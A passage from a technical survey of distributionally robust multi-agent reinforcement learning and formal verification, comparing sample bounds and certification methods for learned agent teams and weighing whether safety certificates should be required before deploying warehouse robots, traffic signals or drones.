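Learning such an equilibrium used to require samples in proportion to the number of joint actions, if the uncertainty set was a total-variation ball around each joint action's outcome. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removes that dependence while keeping the same uncertainty set. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the older and newer bounds are

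$$\frac{S H^3 D \prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{S A_* H^5 D^4}{\varepsilon^4}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps, $A_i$ the number of actions of player $i$, $A_*$ the largest of these, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted gap from equilibrium. $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and $1/\rho$, taking the smallest $\rho$ if players differ.

The algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state, the players repeatedly choose actions, and the simulator draws a batch of next states for the joint action they chose. Each player computes its own worst case from that one batch and adjusts its strategy. The average error of this estimate depends on the batch size and the spread of future values, not on the number of states or joint actions. The algorithm therefore never has to estimate the outcome of every joint action.

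The saving applies only to large teams. With five actions, 20 steps, $\rho = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the older bound for two agents is 2 million samples per state, and the new one is 160 billion. The bounds are about equal for nine agents, and for 50 the older one is about $7 \times 10^{39}$, while the new one is still 160 billion, apart from the logarithmic factors. But $S$, the number of joint states, usually grows exponentially with the team too. Wang also assumes known rewards and a simulator that can start from any state and joint action.

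*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) allows very large or infinite state spaces. Its bound is $H^9 d^3/\varepsilon^4$, where $d$ is the number of features that describe an agent's state and action. The bound assumes that the features are known and that each agent's expected reward and next-state probabilities are linear in them for every policy the other agents might follow. If the features just list every state and action, $d$ equals $S A_*$, and the bound again grows with the number of joint states.

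Gai and Shi also use a different uncertainty set, which averages over the other agents' actions before applying the worst case. In an example from Wang, two equally likely joint actions lead to states worth 0 and 1, and the adversary may move half of the probability. If the worst case is applied to each joint action separately, the values are 0 and 0.5, which average to 0.25. If the averaging comes first, each state has probability one half, so the adversary can move all the probability to the state worth 0, and the value is 0. An equilibrium under one definition therefore need not be an equilibrium under the other.

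Even a robust equilibrium can be a poor outcome for a cooperative team. Suppose two robots earn 10 points for pushing a heavy box together, lose 1 if only one pushes, and get nothing if neither does. Never pushing is an equilibrium, since a robot that starts pushing alone loses a point. The sample bounds guarantee only that training comes close to some equilibrium, which could be this one.

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents in a cooperative team can fail to coordinate if each prepares for its own worst case. The southern robot's worst case may be a wet southern lane and the western robot's a wet western lane, although both robots will face the same floor conditions. The paper's method instead computes all the agents' values in the single environment that is worst for the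 team. It works with VDN and QMIX if those methods can represent the team's values in every environment in the set.

The theorem states that the robust team value is no higher than the best value achievable in the real environment, provided that environment belongs to the set. Standard theory for this kind of set extends the bound to the value the robust policy achieves there, but only if the values are exact, and a trained network's estimates aren't. The proof also assumes that the agents' observations together reveal the full state. In simulated building climate control and StarCraft, the method outperformed non-robust training when conditions changed, which is evidence that it helps but not a certificate for the trained networks.

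### How large a team each method has handled

The table gives the largest team in the experiments discussed so far, but a method may be able to handle larger ones. "Any" network size means the method doesn't analyse the network's internal structure.

| Method | Property | Perturbation set | Largest team | Network size | Run time | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver (Katz and colleagues) | No forbidden action | A range for each reading | One network at a time | 300 ReLUs | Seconds to days | One step, certain apart from rounding |
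| Smoothing (Mu and colleagues) | Unchanged actions; minimum team reward | Small $\ell_2$ errors for each agent | 10 | Any | 10,000 network runs per vote | Statistical, with doubts about its correction for many agents |
| Message ensemble (Sun and colleagues) | Action supported by true messages; minimum reward | A minority of false messages | 10 | Any | 36 network runs per decision | Certain if the agent tries every subset |
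| ReBAR (Dong and colleagues) | No collision | Bounded position errors | 10, in pairs | 40 hidden units | 201 to 322 seconds per pair | Whole run, if the proof succeeds |
| Factored shield (an earlier method, as surveyed by Garg and colleagues) | No unsafe joint state | Every move in a finite model | 4 | Any | A lookup per step, once computed | Whole run, if the model is right |
| Decision trees (Farooq and Iqbal) | Probability of collision and other events | None | 7 | Trees with about 1,800 questions | 3 hours 46 minutes | An estimate for the networks |
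| RNN-ProVe (Marzari and Marchesini) | Share of memories that lead to a forbidden action | Memories judged possible | 2 | Memory of 32 numbers | 48 milliseconds after training | An estimate, because its error bound has gaps |
| Robust Markov game (Wang) | Near-equilibrium in worst-case average reward | Transition probabilities within $\rho$ | Any, in theory | No neural network | Set by the sample bound | High probability, for a finite game |

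No team in the experiments has more than ten agents, and the three methods that reached ten treat agents, messages or pairs separately. Learned barrier functions have controlled 1,024 simulated agents, but they are not in the table because nobody has proved that the trained functions are valid. The run times aren't directly comparable, because some cover a single decision and others a complete analysis.

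These results do not cover teams of language-model agents. Language models are transformers, usually with billions of parameters, so a verifier would have to handle attention and long histories in networks far larger than the control networks verified so far. Their inputs and outputs are also harder to specify. A range of half a metre around a sensor reading has a clear meaning, but there is no equally natural range around a sentence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, a 20-fragment reply has about $10^{94}$ possible forms, and engineers would have to specify which are forbidden. A vote over subsets of messages could still work if the agent had to choose from a short list of actions, because voting only requires running the model. The certificate would cover that choice, but not the text the agent sends to its teammates or the actions that follow.

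## Should a certificate be a condition of deployment?

None of the methods described so far certifies a large learned team over a whole run. Several researchers nevertheless hold that such teams should not operate in dangerous settings without a guarantee. Their case rests on four premises:

1. A failure of the team would be grave.
2. Testing cannot rule out such a failure.
3. A certificate would cover the failures that matter.
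4. Developers can obtain one.

A requirement follows only if all four hold and nothing cheaper gives the same protection.

Marzari and colleagues call formal verification essential for safety-critical reinforcement learning because tests can miss rare failures. Farooq and Iqbal write that drone swarms and autonomous vehicle fleets require formal guarantees as well as measured performance. Kantaros takes a similar view in *CPS*, the abstract of the US project on certified multi-agent control, but treats such guarantees as an open problem. That is evidence against the premise that developers can obtain them.

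*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest version of the argument, for AI in general. It proposes that AI systems with risks comparable to those of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices should meet safety standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk, developers would have to show that their system is safe, and tests alone would not be enough. Dalrymple led a programme on this idea at ARIA, a UK government research funding agency. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, one original aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

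But Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper limit on the probability of harm in place of a proof about every network, and they would let developers argue for that limit from tests, theory or both.

### What a guarantee would consist of

In the 2024 proposal, a guarantee has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the model. At the warehouse crossing, the world model might contain limits on braking, sensor error and the other robot's speed. The specification might forbid contact between moving robots, and the verifier could be a reachability tool.

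Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to check. An automated search for failures that adapts to the system's responses, like the attacks on Go programs, is at about level 4 or 5. They consider a guarantee strong only at level 8 or above, where engineers know how much of the range of possible situations the search has covered.

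A proof within a model is only as good as the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues note, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

A robot that decides five times per second takes 144,000 steps in an eight-hour shift. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the guarantee for a shift is only about 87%. Raising it to 99.9% requires an $\epsilon$ of about one in 144 million.

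Under the 3/n rule, establishing such a low error rate by observation alone takes about 432 million steps in which the model held, or a thousand days of continuous operation by one robot. But those thousand days contain 3,000 shifts, and if none had a collision, they would support the same 99.9% without a proof. So a proof saves no testing here unless engineers can justify its assumptions another way, such as by testing the brakes on the worst floor they expect.

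The proof still has advantages. It covers every error within the model's limits, including errors an attacker chooses. After retraining the network, engineers can rerun the verifier and reuse their evidence about brakes and floors, whereas a record of collision-free shifts would no longer describe the policy in use. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such reuse to spread the cost of verification over many systems.

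### How grave is a failure, and what can tests exclude?

Many teams of learned agents cannot hurt anyone directly. If a dispatch policy sends the wrong van, a parcel arrives late, and the company can weigh the cost of such mistakes against the cost of preventing them. The same is true of a routing policy in a warehouse where a separate system prevents collisions. A compulsory certificate would protect these companies from losses they already have reason to avoid. This reasoning does not extend to ambulance dispatch, where similar software could harm a patient by sending the wrong vehicle.

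The stakes also depend on the number of agents. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), MARL could help coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Small changes in how these devices run could free up as much energy as several big power plants. Although one charger switching on at the wrong time is harmless, a million doing so together could disrupt the grid as badly as losing those plants.

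The University of Oxford also says that the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting MARL. The claim comes from the announcement of a project to develop such guarantees, so it isn't neutral evidence, but it does suggest that some customers will insist on guarantees even if no law requires them.

Testing cannot rule out very rare failures or new attacks, but it can bound the rate of more common failures. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a million miles of safe driving show a low failure rate under the same conditions, but they add that the conditions may change in response to the system. For example, people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

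They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for requiring proofs, because bridge engineers calculate loads and add generous margins without proving that a bridge can never fall.

### What a certificate would leave out

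A certificate against small sensor errors does not cover false messages, hijacked teammates or wet floors. Marzari and colleagues leave open whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to the policy together with its environment, or to a range of environments. Anyone drafting a legal requirement would have to decide this first.

The certified radius may also be too small to matter. Most of the radii that Mu and colleagues certified correspond to 10 to 40 centimetres on the warehouse scale, though this conversion is only illustrative because the radii come from small games. If each beam of a 64-beam scanner is wrong by 2 centimetres, the combined error is 16 centimetres, and at 5 centimetres per beam it is 40. If dust shifts a single reading by two metres, the error is far outside these radii. An authority that demanded a certificate without specifying a radius could therefore receive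 one whose radius is too small to be useful.

A guarantee can stop applying when the job changes. Suppose the warehouse starts stacking loads so high that they block part of each robot's scanner. The old proof is still correct, but only for robots whose scanners are unobstructed.

A certified minimum reward also gives no protection against mistakes in the reward itself. At the crossing, a minimum of 0 on every run rules out crashes only because the penalty for a collision is much larger than the reward for a crossing. If managers raise the reward for crossing from 1 point to 20 to speed up deliveries, a run in which one robot gets across before a crash scores 10, so the same minimum now allows it.

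Requiring a certificate could make teams of agents less useful. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. If approval depended on the certified radius, developers would have a reason to prefer policies that rarely change their action, such as one that always waits. The rule would therefore have to demand useful performance as well.

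### Can developers obtain one, and at what price?

For teams of more than about ten agents, developers usually can't obtain a certificate unless the property can be checked one agent or one pair at a time. Marzari and colleagues add that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, and that researchers have no standard benchmarks for guarantees over many steps. An authority would therefore struggle to compare the certificates that developers submit.

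A requirement to certify whole teams would ban most learned teams for now. That may be the right outcome where a conventional controller does nearly as well. But if tests show that a learned team causes five collisions a year where the conventional controller causes ten, and nobody can certify the learned team, the requirement leads to five extra collisions a year.

Certified controllers can also be slower. Suppose one pass through a robot's network takes 2 milliseconds and can handle 100 noisy readings at once. A vote over 10,000 readings then takes 0.2 seconds, during which a robot at 1.5 metres per second travels 30 centimetres. Smoothing methods that certify only the total reward avoid this delay. With a shield, a robot may instead need more space. The robot that prepared for a hostile teammate had to start braking at 4.8 metres instead of 1.4, so it would need about twelve times as much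 clear floor around it.

Some kinds of proof are becoming easier to produce. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* describes a four-week project in which AI agents helped verify parts of a messaging app's protocol. ARIA (2025) said it had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part of its programme because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency later shifted the main focus of its applications strand, which had funded the Oxford grid project, towards cybersecurity.

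Progress in verifying ordinary software could make a safety layer easier to verify, since the layer can be ordinary software. Such progress does not solve the main difficulties with robot teams, which are large networks and a physical environment that someone has to model.

### The critics and the replies

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that even small language models, with a few billion parameters, are far too large to verify, and that proofs about exact numbers may not apply to computers that round. He also objects that the 2024 proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world. He would prefer developers to list the dangers and explain why each would or wouldn't occur.

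The objection about size is weaker for robots because control networks are usually far smaller than language models. Rounding matters mainly when a proof has almost no margin. The objection about the world model is harder to answer.

Nora Ammann, who worked on the 2024 proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, engineers can assume that a robot brakes at anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second squared, instead of at exactly 1. The longest stopping distance from a speed of 1.5 metres per second then rises from about 1.1 metres to 1.4, and the proof holds on every floor where the braking stays within that range. A monitor can check the actual braking against the range and switch to a more cautious controller if the braking is too weak. However, the monitor may detect a slippery floor only once the robot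 is sliding, so the cautious controller has to work on that floor too.

Ammann cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its developers approximated the contact between the soft rubber and the ball with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. She acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error limit, so the example shows that engineers can model messy physics usefully, but not that they can guarantee the result.

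One critic Ammann quotes notes that engineers verified the software of the Perseverance Mars lander but not the landing itself. A limited proof can still remove a whole class of failures. Ammann cites a US defence research programme that showed how formal methods can eliminate exploitable software bugs. In a warehouse, a proof could establish that the emergency-stop software never ignores a stop command. The brakes might still fail, but inspectors could then concentrate on them.

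Explicit assumptions are also easier to check. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state the assumptions behind their risk figures, and that regulators can challenge them. Farooq and Iqbal named their source for the 1% collision limit, so anyone can check it and find that its current edition doesn't support the figure. But stating an assumption helps only if somebody checks it, and a robotics conference had accepted the paper anyway.

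Ammann considers the approach best suited to fields with solid science, such as power grids and supply chains, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest accounting for people by proving safety for every behaviour in a stated set. For example, a safety proof for a robot could assume that a pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The proof would then cover almost any walker, but the robot would often stop for people who did not intend to cross its path.

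Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann agree on more than the talk's title suggests. Both want verification to be one of several methods, and they disagree mainly about how much it can achieve and how soon.

### Four possible rules

An authority could require developers to certify the whole team of learned agents. This would give the strongest protection, but each new version of the networks would need a new proof. Ammann suggests using cryptography to confirm that a proof belongs to the system in use, which could prevent a fleet from starting with unverified networks.

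A deployment rule could require a certificate only for a safety layer around the team. A shield could serve as this layer, but Garg and colleagues note that shields need known dynamics. Another option is the Simplex arrangement, which has a simple backup controller. In a version Ammann describes, engineers have to verify recovery over only about two time steps. Retraining the learned networks doesn't invalidate the proof, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the team does its job.

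Under a third rule, the authority would accept a safety case that combines tests, monitoring and limits on use. Redundant parts can make such a case much stronger than a test record for the whole system. Suppose tests show that the network causes a dangerous approach in at most 1 crossing in 10,000, and that a separate brake fails in at most 1 such approach in 10,000. If the failures are independent, at most 1 crossing in 100 million ends in a collision. Showing each part's rate with 95% confidence takes 30,000 trials without a failure, whereas showing the combined rate by testing the whole system would take 300 million. The combined figure from the separate tests has at least 90% confidence. But the calculation fails if the network and the brake rely on the same scanner, because dust could then disable both. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after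 which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

Finally, the authority could base its requirements on how severe a failure would be and how often the system risks one. Suppose it allows one warehouse collision a year. A fleet with ten crossings a day would need about 11,000 collision-free test runs to show it meets this limit. A fleet with 10,000 crossings a day would need about 11 million, which few developers could manage outside a simulator. The quieter fleet could therefore rely on tests, while the busier one would need redundancy or a certified layer. If attacks are likely, a clean test record is not enough for either fleet.

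This fourth rule fits the evidence best, because it requires proof where tests are inadequate and does not ban teams whose mistakes cost only money. Its weakness is that someone must judge the severity of mistakes in advance, and developers gain by underestimating it. The authority would also have to review its decision when a small fleet grows.

| Rule | Warehouse fleet | City traffic signals | Drone team over people |
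|---|---|---|---|
| Certify the whole team | Proof of no collisions for the full fleet, despite sensor errors, false messages and breakdowns | Proof that queues stay within limits across the city, despite faulty sensors | Proof of separation and safe landing, despite wind, lost messages and a failed drone |
| Certify a safety layer | Proof of the stopping rule, with brake tests on the worst floor | Check that no conflicting lights are ever green together | Proof for the separation filter, flight boundary and emergency descent |
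| Accept a safety case | Trial runs, separate brake tests, speed limits near people | Simulation, gradual rollout, queue monitoring, backup timings | Flight hours, parachute tests, limits on wind and crowds |
| Set the demand by severity and exposure | Safety case behind fences, certified layer where people walk | Certified layer for the lights, safety case for their timing | Certified layer and safety case |

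In a warehouse, a fence may reduce the danger more than any change to the networks. If the robots work behind a fence, a collision mostly damages goods, and a safety case is proportionate. Where people walk among the robots, a certified layer is realistic because the robots can stop and their motion is simple. A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second, brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared and decides every 0.2 seconds needs up to 1.7 metres to stop for a standing person. Its scanner can't detect someone that far around a shelf, so the evidence has to include a map of blind corners. Lowering the speed at those corners to 0.5 metres per second cuts the stopping distance to less than 0.3 metres. The robot needs more room if the person is walking towards it. Certifying the whole fleet would mainly add guarantees about traffic flow.

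Traffic signals have a safety layer that is easy to check. A junction with eight groups of lights, each either green or not, has 256 combinations and 65,536 possible changes between them, so a program can check them all. If the lights obey the layer, no network error or false sensor reading can produce conflicting greens. The timing can still cause harm, for example if a queue backs up across a railway crossing or delays an ambulance. A certificate against small sensor errors wouldn't prevent this, because the policy's normal timing may be the cause. Simulations with failed sensors and a trial at a few junctions would be more useful, as would a monitor that returns the lights to fixed timings when queues grow too long. An approval that expires would also suit signals, since traffic patterns change.

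Drones flying over people are the hardest case, because a fault can kill someone below and a drone with a failed motor may be unable to hover. Suppose the authority allows one serious accident per million flight hours. A hundred drones flying eight hours a day would need about ten years to collect the three million accident-free hours that would support this rate. With parachutes, the fleet would meet the limit if the control system loses a drone at most once in 1,000 hours and a parachute fails at most once in 1,000 uses. Engineers could support these figures with 3,000 flight hours without losing a drone, which would take the fleet about four days, and 3,000 successful parachute tests.

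But a mid-air collision can destroy two drones and their parachutes at once, so the two failures are no longer independent. This is the strongest reason to require a certified separation filter. The proof would have to cover position errors, gusts and a teammate that stops responding, and the operator would have to ground the team when the wind exceeds the stated limit. Farooq and Iqbal have the closest result for a whole team, but it covers seven simulated drones on a grid with accurate sensors. Until a developer can certify a suitable filter, a team that uses learned policies could gather flight hours over fields and closed sites, where a falling drone is unlikely to hit anyone.
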